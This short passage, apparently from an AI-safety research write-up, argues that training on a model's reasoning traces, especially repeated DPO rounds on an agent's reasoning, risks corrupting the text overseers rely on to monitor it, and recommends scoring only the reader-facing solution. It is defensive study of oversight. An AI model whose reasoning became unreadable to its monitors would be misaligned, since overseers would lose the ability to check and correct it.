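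Until someone has run such a test on the model, the cautious choice is to score and train only the solution written for the reader. If the model writes a single trace, one round of DPO on maths pairs seems an acceptable risk. Repeated rounds on an agent's reasoning are harder to justify, because they are close to online training and affect the text that its overseers most need to read.
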